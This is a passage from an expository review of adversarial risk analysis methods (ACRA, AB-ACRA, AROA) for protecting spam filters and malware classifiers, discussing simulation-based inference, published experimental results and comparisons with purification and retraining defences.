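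The number of draws also varies from item to item. An item unlike anything in the clean data may take a very long time to match, and the published procedure sets no limit on draws. An attacker could slow a filter down by sending strange emails, so a defender would need a limit and a rule for handling items that reach it.

The defender could run much of the simulation in advance, though. Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the email that arrived, provided the simulated attacker's options depend only on *x*. The defender could store millions of simulated pairs, each an original and its altered version, and search them for matches when an email arrives. Searching would be much faster than running new simulations, but rare forms would still have few close matches.

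### What the developers say about scale

In the abstract of the 2024 version of AB-ACRA, Gallego and colleagues call ABC an initial procedure and state that large problems need an alternative that works during training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, published in October 2025 by a team that includes two of the same researchers, explains more directly that ABC scales poorly with the number of features.

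The 2025 paper uses a different method for its own reactive defence. It treats every training example $x_i$ as a candidate original and weights it by how likely the attack would be to turn it into *x′*:

$$w_i = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i)}{\sum_k p(x' \mid x_k)}$$

This involves no rejected draws, but the defender has to keep the whole training set and needs a formula for $p(x' \mid x_i)$. Attacks that search step by step for the best alteration usually have no such formula, so the defender can only simulate them, which is the situation ABC was meant for. Because of these computational problems, most of the paper's experiments are on protection during training. It describes sequential neural posterior estimation as promising but leaves such methods to future work.

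### Neural networks instead of matching

Neural posterior estimation starts from the same kind of simulations as ABC but does not discard any. Deistler and colleagues explain that it uses pairs of causes and simulated results to train a neural network, which takes in a result and gives a probability distribution over the causes. In the ball example, they trained a network on 1,000 simulated throws and then obtained the distribution of angles for three different distances without simulating more throws.

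For the filter, the training pairs would be originals and their altered versions, from steps 1 to 3 of AB-ACRA. Write $q_\phi(x \mid x')$ for the probability that a network with parameters *φ* gives to the original *x* when it receives *x′*. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log q_\phi(x \mid x')$$

over the simulated pairs. This penalty is small when the network gave a high probability to the true original, and its average is lowest when the network's probabilities equal $p(X = x \mid X' = x')$. For example, if 30 percent of the emails with both words started with the spam word alone, a network that gives this original a 30 percent probability has an average penalty of 0.61. The penalty is 0.69 if the network says 50 percent, and 0.76 if it says 10 percent.

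The defender doesn't have to choose a tolerance or pick the summary statistics by hand. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that a network can learn the statistics. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out that the trained network needs only a single pass for each new observation, and that the free toolkits sbi and BayesFlow have made the approach practical in fields from neuroscience to epidemiology. Statisticians call such inference amortized because the initial computation is spread over all later uses, which suits a filter that has to handle millions of emails.

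Nobody appears to have published an application of these methods to ACRA or AB-ACRA as of December 2026. The methods would need some adaptation because they usually use normalizing flows, which are designed for continuous quantities such as an angle, whereas the original of an email or a program here is a long list of yes-or-no features. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) describes normalizing flows as networks built from reversible transformations. A network that predicts the features one at a time, each given the previous ones, would be a more natural choice.

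The defender would also have to train the network again when circumstances change. *PriorGuide* (2025) is about changing the prior distribution after training, which here would mean updating how common each original is assumed to be. A new model of the attacker is a bigger change because it alters the simulations. Retraining the filter also alters them, since the simulated attackers base their beliefs on the filter.

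A more serious problem arises when an attacker does something the simulations don't cover. Deistler and colleagues warn that inference can go badly wrong when the simulator can't produce anything like the observed data. In ABC with a tight tolerance, the defender would at least notice that almost no draws match, but a network returns a distribution for any input. The network may also be open to evasion, since the attacker controls its input. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* tests networks by their coverage, for instance by checking whether regions that should contain the true cause 90 percent of the time do. A defender could run this check on simulated emails, but it would only test the network against the simulator and wouldn't show whether the simulator matches real spammers.

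The defender may not need to infer the original. The simulations also produce a label for each altered item, so the defender could train a network to predict the label directly from *x′*. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, this would approximate $p(y \mid X' = x')$ without the averaged rule's error or a distribution over thousands of possible originals. But the result would be a new classifier trained on simulated attacks, so the defence would no longer be reactive.

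## Results on spam

Naveiro and colleagues published spam experiments with the original form of ACRA in 2019. They trained a naive Bayes filter, had a simulated spammer alter the spam in the test mail, and compared the unprotected filter's decisions with ACRA's. They also compared ACRA with a version of it that assumes common knowledge.

### One added word

Most of the experiments use Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. Its features are how often each of 48 words and six single characters occurs in an email, and three measures of runs of capital letters (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Spambase*, 1999). Naveiro and colleagues left out the capital-letter measures and recorded only whether each of the 54 words and characters, all of which they call words, occurs at all. They trained the filter on 75 percent of the emails, tested it on the remaining 1,150 or so,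 and repeated this for 100 random splits.

The simulated spammer could add at most one word to each spam email. The spammer's gain, loss, cost per word and appetite for risk were fixed at the values given earlier, which are at the centre of the distributions from which ACRA draws its attackers. The spammer also knew the exact value of *r*, the probability around which ACRA centres the attacker's beliefs, for each version of the email.

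The table shows the average results under the 0/1 utility when *k*, the fraction that sets the spread of the attacker's beliefs, is 0.1. The figures for unaltered mail come from Rios Insua and colleagues (2020).

| Filter and test mail | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered mail | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, attacked mail | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
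| ACRA, attacked mail | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

Of 1,000 attacked emails, 394 are spam and 606 are legitimate. The unprotected filter delivers 197 of the spam emails and blocks 41 of the legitimate ones. ACRA delivers 70 spam emails and blocks 12 legitimate ones. Delivering every email would give an accuracy of 61 percent.

Under attack, the unprotected filter's false negative rate had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across splits. Each test set had about 450 spam emails, so chance in the choice of test emails would account for only about two points. The one added word must therefore have done far more damage in some splits than in others. Naveiro and colleagues don't explain this, but a possible cause is a word that hardly ever occurs in spam, because the weight naive Bayes gives it then depends on whether a few particular emails end up in the training data. ACRA's false negative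 rate had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points.

### A misplaced decimal point

The papers print the false positive rate of naive Bayes as 0.680, not 0.068, and Naveiro Flores repeats the figure. It can't be right, because the accuracy follows from the two error rates and the share of spam:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 0.606 \times \text{FPR} - 0.394 \times \text{FNR}$$

For attacked mail, a false positive rate of 0.680 would give

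$$1 - 0.412 - 0.197 = 0.391$$

while 0.068 gives

$$1 - 0.041 - 0.197 = 0.762$$

The false-positive rate printed as 0.680 should be 0.068. A rate of 0.680 is incompatible with the printed accuracy of 0.761 on altered mail. On unaltered mail, it would mean an accuracy of 0.513, whereas 0.068 gives 0.884, close to the printed 0.886. The axis of the corresponding plot in Naveiro Flores's thesis also ends at 0.08. The standard deviation printed as 0.100 should probably be 0.010. With the misprint, ACRA appears to have cut false positives by a factor of 36, when the real factor was 3.6.

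### Other penalties and other values of *k*

Naveiro and colleagues repeated the test with utilities of −2, −5 and −10 for blocking a legitimate email. ACRA had higher accuracy and average utility than the attacked naive Bayes filter in every case. As expected, heavier penalties lowered ACRA's false positive rate and raised its false negative rate.

With a utility of −10, ACRA's average utility per email in the plots is between about 0.5 and 0.8, and the attacked naive Bayes filter's is between about 0.1 and 0.4. Delivering every email would average 0.21, so the unprotected filter may have been little better than no filter under this attack.

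They also tried ten values of *k* from 0.01 to 0.9. Both of ACRA's error rates rose with *k*. This is expected, because the simulated spammer's beliefs matched the centre of ACRA's distribution exactly, which made the smallest *k* the closest to the truth.

### How well informed the spammer was

Knowing *r* gives a spammer only a rough idea of what ACRA will do with an email, although Naveiro and colleagues call their spammer a worst-case adversary for knowing it. A spammer who could see ACRA's decisions, for instance through an email account behind the filter, would try each one-word version and send one that gets through.

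ACRA would do no better against this spammer than in the experiment, and probably worse. The versions the spammer would try include every disguise that worked in the experiment, so at least 17.7 percent of the spam would still get through. In the two-word filter, for example, a spammer who noticed that ACRA was delivering emails with the spam word but not the good word would stop adding the good word.

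### Two added words and two more collections

In a second set of tests, the spammer could add up to two words. Naveiro and colleagues used Spambase again, along with Ling-Spam, the collection that Dalvi and colleagues had used, and Enron-Spam, which combines spam with legitimate mail from the energy company Enron. To save time, they had ACRA draw half as many originals as were possible for each email.

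| Collection and filter | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase, ACRA | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam, naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Enron-Spam, ACRA | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam, naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam, ACRA | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

On Spambase, adding a second word lowered the accuracy of naive Bayes but hardly changed that of ACRA, which was 90.5 percent against one added word with the same share of draws. In both cases, ACRA was set up with the number of words the spammer could add. Naveiro and colleagues did not test what happens if the spammer adds two words when ACRA is set up for at most one, or makes a different kind of change, such as misspelling a word.

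On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, two words were enough to get every spam email past naive Bayes in all 100 splits. The filter then stopped no spam but still blocked some legitimate mail, so it was less accurate than delivering every email. The error rates imply that doing so would have been correct for about 74 percent of the emails in Enron-Spam and 83 percent in Ling-Spam.

ACRA was comfortably more accurate than delivering every email on Ling-Spam. On Enron-Spam it was only eight percentage points more accurate, and it blocked about five legitimate emails for every nine spam emails it stopped, which few people would accept. Much of this poor performance is due to the underlying naive Bayes model, which blocked 28 percent of the legitimate emails even though the spammer had not altered them.

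### Where the good words come from

All three collections are old, and their legitimate mail comes from a few narrow sources. Spambase dates from 1999. According to TU Wien's *Spam Mails Dataset* (2025), the Enron collection dates from 2006 and its legitimate mail comes mainly from the inboxes of six employees. Ling-Spam's legitimate mail comes from a single mailing list for linguists.

The origin of Spambase's legitimate mail matters particularly for good-word insertion. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, this mail came from the creators' own work and personal emails, so the name "george" and the telephone area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail. Anyone building a general-purpose filter would have to hide such signs from it or collect legitimate mail much more widely. Naveiro and colleagues kept all 54 words, including these two.

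A spammer who knows that "george" is a good word can disguise spam very effectively by adding it. Someone mailing millions of strangers wouldn't know this, and a filter trained on many people's mail would give the name little weight. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate the damage that one or two added words would do to a general-purpose filter. They may also make ACRA's task easier than usual, because if a few words disguise spam much better than the rest, most simulated spammers will choose them and ACRA can predict the attack with confidence.

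### Accuracy and speed

Naveiro and colleagues used Spambase with one added word to measure how much accuracy ACRA loses when it samples possible originals instead of going through all of them. They did not give speed-ups (the full method's running time divided by the sampled method's) for the smallest sample.

| Draws, as a share of possible originals | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
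|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All originals, no sampling | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 91.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| 50% | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% | 2.00 | 5.30 |
| 25% | 88.5% | 2.1% | 26.0% | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| 10% | 84.1% | 1.6% | 37.0% | – | – |

Halving the number of draws reduces accuracy only slightly. With 10 percent of the draws, ACRA still outperforms the naive Bayes filter under attack, but its false negative rate doubles and varies widely between splits. The samples are then very small, about one draw for an email with 11 possible originals.

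False positives first rose from 1.9 to 3.2 percent, then fell. The rise may be due to repeated checks of the stopping rule, which can flag an email after a few unlucky draws.

The mean speed-ups are much larger than the medians because the stopping rule saves a lot of time on some of the emails that ACRA flags, but none on those it delivers. A mailbox with less spam than Spambase would therefore benefit less. The median is the better guide to how long a legitimate email takes to process.

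In a separate test, Naveiro and colleagues spread the work over a 16-core processor, with 50 percent of the draws and no early stopping. This made classification nearly five times faster. They report only ratios, not seconds per email, so it is hard to tell whether ACRA could keep up with a real mail server's traffic.

### Did ACRA beat naive Bayes on clean mail?

ACRA was more accurate on attacked mail (91.9 percent) than naive Bayes was on unaltered mail (88.6 percent). Naveiro and colleagues found this under all four utility functions, and they say that ACRA outperforms naive Bayes on both attacked and unattacked data.

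Their main explanation, which Dalvi and colleagues also gave for their own filter, is that spammers rarely leave spam unaltered, so mail that looks like unaltered spam is probably legitimate. They also mention an argument that taking an attacker into account works like regularization, or constraining a model during training so that it doesn't fit the quirks of its training data. That argument doesn't fit ACRA well, because ACRA uses the trained naive Bayes model as it is.

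Most of the improvement comes from blocking fewer legitimate emails, as we would expect if the main explanation is right. For every 1,000 emails, naive Bayes makes 116 mistakes on unaltered mail and ACRA makes 81 on attacked mail. Of the 35 mistakes that ACRA avoids, 30 are blocked legitimate emails and five are delivered spam.

The other collections give mixed support. The spammer doesn't alter legitimate mail, so the false positive rates of naive Bayes in the two-word tests are also its rates on unaltered mail. ACRA's rate was less than half that of naive Bayes on Enron-Spam, but almost the same on Ling-Spam. ACRA is also more likely to label an email as spam if it looks disguised, which may have cancelled out the benefit on Ling-Spam.

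If ACRA does better because spammers alter their emails, it should lose this advantage when they don't. The earlier example with the words "seminar" and "thanks" shows how large the loss can be. The unprotected filter made 29 mistakes before the attack, and the corrected filter made one after it. But if the spammers had not attacked, the corrected filter would have delivered 1,100 of the 1,105 spam emails, because it is built on the assumption that all spam contains both words.

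ACRA hedges more than that filter does, so its performance might suffer less, but Naveiro and colleagues do not report how it performs on an unaltered test set. They found that ACRA can exploit a predictable attack so well that it makes fewer mistakes under attack than naive Bayes makes without one. That result gives a defender no reason to use ACRA when there may be no attackers. The code and data are public, so the missing test should be easy to run.

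### Attackers who depart from the forecast

In all these tests the spammer behaved almost exactly as modeled in ACRA. Naveiro and colleagues therefore also tested spammers whose beliefs about the filter differed from those in the model, and compared ACRA with what they call the game-theoretic solution.

This comparator differs from ACRA only in that it fixes the attacker's belief about each version of an email at *r*, while ACRA draws it from a distribution around *r*. It is not the 2004 algorithm of Dalvi and colleagues, in which the spammer looks for the minimum-cost set of changes that gets past plain naive Bayes. The comparison therefore tests whether modeling uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs helps, but not whether ACRA is better than the older method.

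Naveiro and colleagues varied the spammer's beliefs in two ways. In the first design, they drew each belief from a beta distribution centred on *r*, with a variance set to a fraction $k_A$ of the upper bound they also used for ACRA. The spammer's $k_A$ could differ from ACRA's *k*. They acknowledged that using a beta distribution could favour ACRA, which assumes one too. In the second design, they added to *r* a random number drawn uniformly between $-k_A$ and $k_A$.

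They plotted the difference in accuracy for many combinations of *k* and $k_A$. In the first design:

- When the spammer's beliefs stayed close to *r*, the common-knowledge version and ACRA with a small *k* did about equally well.
- When the spammer's beliefs stayed close to *r* but ACRA used a large *k*, ACRA did worse, because it overstated its uncertainty.
- When the spammer's beliefs varied a lot, the common-knowledge version lost accuracy and ACRA held up better.

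ACRA was also the more robust of the two in the second design. Its accuracy stayed above 89 percent for every combination in the first design and above 87 percent in the second.

The two-word filter shows why this pattern occurs. In the table's three cases, spammers whose email contains only the spam word always add the good word, add it 66 percent of the time (as when their beliefs vary as much as the bound allows), or never add it. The numbers are counts of mistakes, under the 0/1 utility, among the 440 emails in every 1,000 that contain the spam word.

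| Filter | All add the word | 66 percent add it | None add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 350 | 255 | 70 |
| Belief fixed at *r* | 90 | 185 | 370 |
| ACRA, *k* = 0.01 | 90 | 185 | 370 |
| ACRA, *k* at the bound | 120 | 120 | 120 |

With its belief fixed at *r*, the filter is sure that every spammer will add the word, so it delivers emails that contain the spam word but not the added one. This is the best policy if the forecast is right, but a poor one if a third of the spammers don't follow it. ACRA with a large *k* blocks emails with the spam word whether or not they also contain the added word. It makes 30 more mistakes than necessary when the forecast is right, but its total doesn't change when the forecast is wrong. ACRA with a very small *k* is no more robust than the common-knowledge version, so the benefit comes from choosing a realistic *k*.

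The last column shows a case that neither design covers. In both designs, the spammers' beliefs vary around *r*, so they are right on average. If all spammers wrongly believed, for example, that the good word makes an email more suspicious, they would never add it, and the common-knowledge filter and ACRA with a small *k* would do far worse than no protection. The experiments also kept the spammer's gains, costs and possible alterations as ACRA assumed them. They show that ACRA can tolerate noise in the attacker's beliefs, which is useful, but a defender has more reason to worry about being consistently wrong about the attacker.

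ACRA's developers also designed the simulated spammers in these tests. That is normal for a first paper on a method, but they are likely to have overlooked the same possibilities in both the attack and the defense. In a stronger test, someone else would design the attack without telling the defender which alterations to expect.

### Later tests with stronger classifiers

Naive Bayes is a weak starting point. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later work from the same group, compares four unprotected classifiers on Spambase over ten repetitions. The attacker alters words without penalty and sends the version that seems least likely to be caught.

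| Unprotected classifier | Accuracy, unaltered mail | Accuracy, attacked mail |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% |

The attack exactly reverses the ranking of the four classifiers, so the random forest goes from best on unaltered mail to worst on attacked mail. It still beats naive Bayes as long as less than about a third of the spam is altered. ACRA's 91.9 percent in the 2019 tests is lower than what the random forest and logistic regression achieve without an attack. A defender therefore needs some evidence that attacks are common before replacing either of these classifiers with naive Bayes and ACRA.

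Gallego's thesis then protects logistic regression and a neural network by changing how they are trained, whereas ACRA leaves the trained model as it is. The two protected classifiers reached 94.6 and 96.0 percent accuracy on attacked mail, compared with 93.1 and 93.7 percent for the unprotected originals on unaltered mail. Gallego suggests that the presence of an attacker regularizes the classifiers, which is more plausible here than for ACRA because the training changed. But this comparison, like the one for ACRA, sets results on attacked mail against results on unaltered mail, so part of the higher accuracy could come from the attack itself.

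## Results on malware

In 2019 and 2020, ACRA's developers also tested their approach on malware in two studies. Alberto Redondo and David Ríos Insua studied a real tool for rewriting malware and proposed AROA as a defence. Víctor Gallego and colleagues edited feature lists and protected a discriminative classifier with AB-ACRA.

### Rewritten programs

In *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Redondo and Ríos Insua studied open-source metamorphic software, which rewrites a program into different code that does the same thing. They extracted features from the program files with a hybrid framework, which in malware analysis usually means one that combines features of the code with records of its behavior when run. Standard detection algorithms performed poorly on the rewritten malware.

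The rewritten programs still behave as before, so records of their behaviour should help a hybrid detector, but they may not be enough if the detector uses naive Bayes. If rewriting changes ten features of the code and each change halves the odds of malware, the odds fall by a factor of about 1,000, which could easily outweigh the evidence from the program's behaviour. Naive Bayes counts all ten changes separately, even if they always occur together and are therefore one piece of evidence.

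Redondo and Ríos Insua present AROA as an improvement on the standard algorithms and illustrate it with an example. Their abstract doesn't quantify the improvement.

A malware detector may need different utilities from a spam filter. The spam experiments penalized blocking legitimate mail more heavily, but a missed malicious file may do more harm than a false alarm. A heavy penalty for missed malware makes the detector harder to fool, even without a model of the attacker. For example, if a correct decision has utility 1, a false alarm 0 and a missed malicious file −5, the detector should flag any file with more than a 14 percent probability of being malware. If obfuscation lowers that probability from 90 to 30 percent, the detector still flags the file. A fair test of AROA under such a utility should therefore compare it with an unprotected detector that uses the same low threshold.

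The journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2020 with the same abstract as the preprint. A summary by the researchers' institute describes the same structure, starting with the hybrid detector, then the damage done by metamorphic malware, and then AROA. Neither mentions additional experiments.

### Four classes and one changed feature

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* tests AB-ACRA on four classes of files: trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs. Half of the files were malware from VirusTotal, and the other half were harmless files from clean copies of Windows 7 and 8. The 76 features cover processor instructions, system calls, registers, keywords, symbols and imported functions.

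The underlying classifier was multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. Gallego and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the files with a penalty on large coefficients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for ten random splits. The simulated attacker could change at most one feature of each malicious file. The standard deviation of accuracy across splits was about one percentage point.

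| Method | Test files | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Unaltered | 68% |
| Unprotected | Attacked | 52% |
| Uniform guess over nearby originals | Attacked | 52% |
| AB-ACRA | Attacked | 66% |

AB-ACRA recovered 14 of the 16 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. It started from a low baseline, though, because the unprotected classifier under attack was hardly more accurate than labelling every file harmless, which would be right about 50 percent of the time.

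The attack changed only the malware, which made up half of the files, so the unprotected classifier's accuracy on malware must have fallen by 32 points. If it labelled 90 percent of the harmless files correctly, for instance, its accuracy on malware would have fallen from 46 to 14 percent.

These figures understate how much malware the classifier would stop, because labelling a trojan as adware counts as a mistake even though the file still gets flagged. Gallego and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these tests, so AB-ACRA may have gained its 14 points by stopping more malware, by naming its type more accurately, or partly by raising fewer false alarms. The false positive rate matters to anyone thinking of using it, since most files on an ordinary computer are harmless and even a low rate would produce many false alarms.

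As in the spam experiments, there is no result for the protected classifier on unaltered files. The 68 percent is for the unprotected one.

### The uniform guess

AB-ACRA runs the classifier on several possible originals and averages the outputs. Averaging over similar files might help even if the originals were chosen crudely, since it could smooth out the effect of one changed feature. The uniform guess tests this possibility by treating all 76 files that differ from the received one in exactly one feature as equally likely originals, without modeling what an attacker would want to change.

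It made no difference to accuracy, and a simplified case with two classes shows why. Suppose the classifier gives the received file a 20 percent probability of being malware, and would have given the true original 80 percent. The other 75 candidates average 20 percent, because most features have little influence. The uniform guess then gives

$$\frac{1}{76}\times 0.80 + \frac{75}{76}\times 0.20 \approx 0.21$$

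and the file gets through. A method that put 60 percent of the weight on the true original would give 0.56 and flag the file.

Naveiro Flores attributes AB-ACRA's advantage over the uniform guess to its explicit model of the attacker. That probably explains much of the advantage, but the two methods differ in other ways. AB-ACRA draws its candidates from a model of clean data, so it accounts for how common each original is. It also includes the possibility that the file arrived unaltered, as every harmless file in the test did. The uniform guess excludes that possibility.

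The approximate matching may help too. AB-ACRA compares only the 12 most influential features and, in the pseudocode, a tolerance of 1 lets one of them differ. A clean file that differs from the received file in a single influential feature therefore counts as a match even if no simulated attacker changed it. One could separate these effects by running AB-ACRA with the same data model and tolerance but no simulated attack. Gallego and colleagues did not report this test, so it isn't clear how many of the 14 points come from the attacker model.

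### Sample size and tolerance

AB-ACRA needed few samples. With a tolerance of 2, it beat the unprotected classifier using only five sampled originals per file, and its accuracy soon levelled off as the number rose to 100, the highest plotted. This is plausible because the average only has to be accurate enough to pick the right label. If the classifier's probabilities for the sampled originals have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 13 points with five samples and 7 with 20. Errors of this size can change the label of a borderline file, but are unlikely to change the label of a file whose leading class is 40 points ahead.

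Accuracy falls at looser tolerances because, with only 12 features to compare, a tolerance of 7, the highest tested, excludes very little. If each feature of a simulated file matched the received file only half the time, about 81 percent of the simulated files would still pass. Since half of the clean files are harmless, the detector would then tend to label everything harmless, and its accuracy would approach 50 percent.

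For the final comparison, Naveiro Flores chose a tolerance of 1 because it gave reasonable results with moderate computation. The thesis doesn't give the time per file, so it is unclear whether a scanner could run AB-ACRA on every program a user opens.

### A well-informed defender

In these tests the defender knew a great deal about the attacker. Gallego and colleagues centred the defender's distributions for the attacker's utilities and beliefs on the true values and set the variances to 10 percent of the upper bound that Naveiro and colleagues had used for spam. If the attacker thought a file had a 50 percent chance of passing as harmless, the defender's draws for that probability had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The uniform guess also used knowledge about the attacker, since it relied on the attacker changing exactly one feature.

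The uncertainty about utilities had no effect at all. The attacker gained 0.7 for getting any type of malware labelled harmless and nothing otherwise. With a single harmless class, the expected utility of sending version *z* is

$$u \times p_A(\text{harmless} \mid z)$$

where $p_A$ is the attacker's belief. Each simulated attacker has one value of *u* for the file in hand, and multiplying every version's chance by the same number doesn't change which is highest. The defender could have replaced 0.7 with any other positive number and made the same forecast. So the tests cannot show whether AB-ACRA copes with an attacker whose aims the defender has misjudged.

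Gallego and colleagues call their attacker a worst case because it knows the classifier's probabilities. But it assesses each candidate version by averaging the classifier's outputs for 40 random files that differ from that version in one feature, which is less accurate than running the classifier on the version itself. An attacker who ran the classifier on each version directly and sent one that it labelled harmless would evade the unprotected classifier at least as often as theirs does.

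More importantly, the 66 percent accuracy was measured against an attacker who doesn't know about AB-ACRA and targets the unprotected classifier. Someone with a copy of the protected detector could keep modifying the malware until it evaded detection.

### Edited features and working programs

Redondo and Ríos Insua altered programs and then extracted their features. Gallego and colleagues altered the features directly, which is much simpler, but the altered features can describe a program that nobody could build. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) require every altered file to remain executable and keep its original malicious behaviour. Their attacker can, for example, append harmless content, rename sections of the file or replace code with equivalent code.

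Editing one of the 76 features doesn't guarantee that the malware will still work. Changing a feature from 1 to 0 means removing something, and a trojan that records keystrokes will stop working if it loses the system call it uses to read them. Adding a system call is easier, but it usually also adds an imported function and the instructions that make the call, so several features change at once. The simulated attacker could therefore make some changes that a real one couldn't.

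In another respect, the simulated attack was too mild, because the attacker could change only one feature, whereas a rewriting tool can change dozens. Allowing more changes would make AB-ACRA's simulations much slower. Each simulated attacker must compare 77 versions if it can change at most one feature, but there are more than 18 million versions with exactly five changes.

A defender could avoid this search by running real rewriting software on a collection of malware and recording each program's features before and after, since AB-ACRA only needs examples of originals and their altered versions. Every simulated attack would then correspond to a real program. This would combine the more realistic attack of the AROA study with AB-ACRA's wider choice of classifiers, but the forecast would still leave out attacks made with tools the defender didn't have.

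### Detectors that game theorists have built

Neither the AROA preprint nor the AB-ACRA preprint compares its method with a game-theoretic detector on malware. Gallego and colleagues published the final version of AB-ACRA in *Statistical Science* in August 2024, and its abstract does not mention a comparison with a game-theoretic detector or a new malware experiment. The comparison between ACRA and its common-knowledge version used only spam data.

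Gallego and colleagues could easily have run a similar comparison on malware by fixing the simulated attacker's beliefs at their central values instead of drawing them from distributions. In the spam tests, fixing the beliefs made little difference when the real attacker's beliefs were close to those values, as they were in the malware tests. AB-ACRA's 14-point gain is therefore evidence that predicting the attacker helps, but not that accounting for uncertainty in the prediction does.

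Jurečková and colleagues describe two game-theoretic malware detectors. One, from 2022, is trained against an attacker that learns by trial and error. The other, from 2025, combines several detectors and approximates a Nash equilibrium. Their own method repeatedly attacks a detector and retrains it on the altered files. They compared it with an unprotected detector and with one retrained after a single round of attacks, but not with any method from adversarial risk analysis.

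The results show why it matters whether the attacker can respond to the defence. The experiments used a separate random forest for each of three malware families, and in every test the attacker targeted the latest version of the detector. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Malware family | Evaded unprotected detector | Evaded after one retraining | Evaded after repeated retraining |
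|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 46 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Strab | 41 of 53 | 24 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| DCRat | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Retraining once on altered DCRat files hardly helped, because the attacker found other alterations that worked against the new detector. Testing the new detector on the old altered files could easily have hidden this weakness.

With only 50 test files, the zero evasions in the final column are compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6 percent. Jurečková and colleagues report that evading the Strab detector took 3,118 queries on average after repeated retraining, up from 31, but the higher figure comes from the only file that got through. They chose the three families because the attack had worked well on them before, so the unprotected detectors may look worse here than they would on other malware. Still, the attacker in these tests had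 to produce working programs and could respond to each new detector, and AB-ACRA has not yet been tested against such an attacker.

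## Differences from input purification, randomized smoothing and protection in training

ACRA and AB-ACRA derive the likely alterations from what an attacker wants and believes. *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) still makes inferences about the original instance, but without requiring a model of the attacker's decision. The paper is a June 2026 revision of *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*.

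This version of Bayesian protection is general enough to compare with three better-known ways of handling altered inputs. Purification tries to restore the original input and then classifies the result. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and chooses the most common label. Protection in training uses altered examples to train the classifier, which then classifies each new input as received.

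### An attack channel in place of an attacker

The attack channel is now $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, where *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters. The defender knows neither *x* nor *θ*, and averages over both:

$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal D) = \iint p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(x, \theta \mid x', \mathcal D)\, dx\, d\theta$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the clean training data. Each pair of an original item and a parameter set gives a prediction, weighted by the pair's probability given the training data and the item that arrived. This adds uncertainty about the classifier to AB-ACRA's averaged rule. It also covers regression, since *y* can be a number.

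The simplest channel adds Gaussian noise to every feature. Another starts from a standard attack, which moves the input a distance *ε* in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss (a measure of its error), and then adds noise:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell_\theta(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x \ell_\theta(x)\rVert} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

For image classification, Arce and colleagues also built a mixture called MIX, which adds only noise 40 percent of the time and otherwise carries out one of three attacks of this kind. In other experiments, they used a second neural network as the channel and trained it to produce alterations that increase the classifier's error.

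None of these channels includes an attacker's utilities, whereas Gallego and colleagues simulate attackers that have them. Leaving utilities out may be good enough for images, where a defender often knows little about what a typical attacker wants. For spam, it would ignore what a defender knows about spammers, such as their reluctance to delete the sales pitch. ACRA's attack probabilities also form a channel, but that channel depends on the label, which this model does not allow.

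The channel does not depend on the defence either, so it describes an attacker who may have studied the plain classifier but doesn't expect the defender to infer the original input.

### Offline and online weights

To compute the double average, Arce and colleagues draw *S* parameter sets from the posterior, the distribution over parameters that results from training. They use *N* training inputs as candidate originals and weight each one as before, by how likely the attack would be to turn it into *x′*, but now separately for each parameter set $\theta_s$:

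$$\hat p_s(y \mid x') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{si}\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s)$$

The offline defence averages the *S* predictions equally. The online defence weights each one in proportion to

$$L_s(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)$$

which measures how well that parameter set explains the item that arrived.

Suppose one parameter set gives an image a 90 percent probability of showing a 7, another gives it 30 percent, and the image is three times as likely to arrive under the first set. The offline answer averages the two probabilities equally and is 60 percent, while the online answer gives the first set three times the weight and is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 75 percent.

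The two defences give the same answer if the channel does not depend on the parameters, as with pure noise, because $L_s$ is then the same for every set of parameters. Their results differ widely in the regression tests below, so the channel in those tests presumably did depend on the parameters. Arce and colleagues do not state which channel their reactive defences used.

### One restored input

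Many purifiers use a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise. The standard example is DiffPure (2022). As *NADD* (2026) describes, the purifier adds noise to the received input to drown out the alteration, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. Some of the alteration survives if the defender adds too little noise, but with too much, the network may produce an item of a different class.

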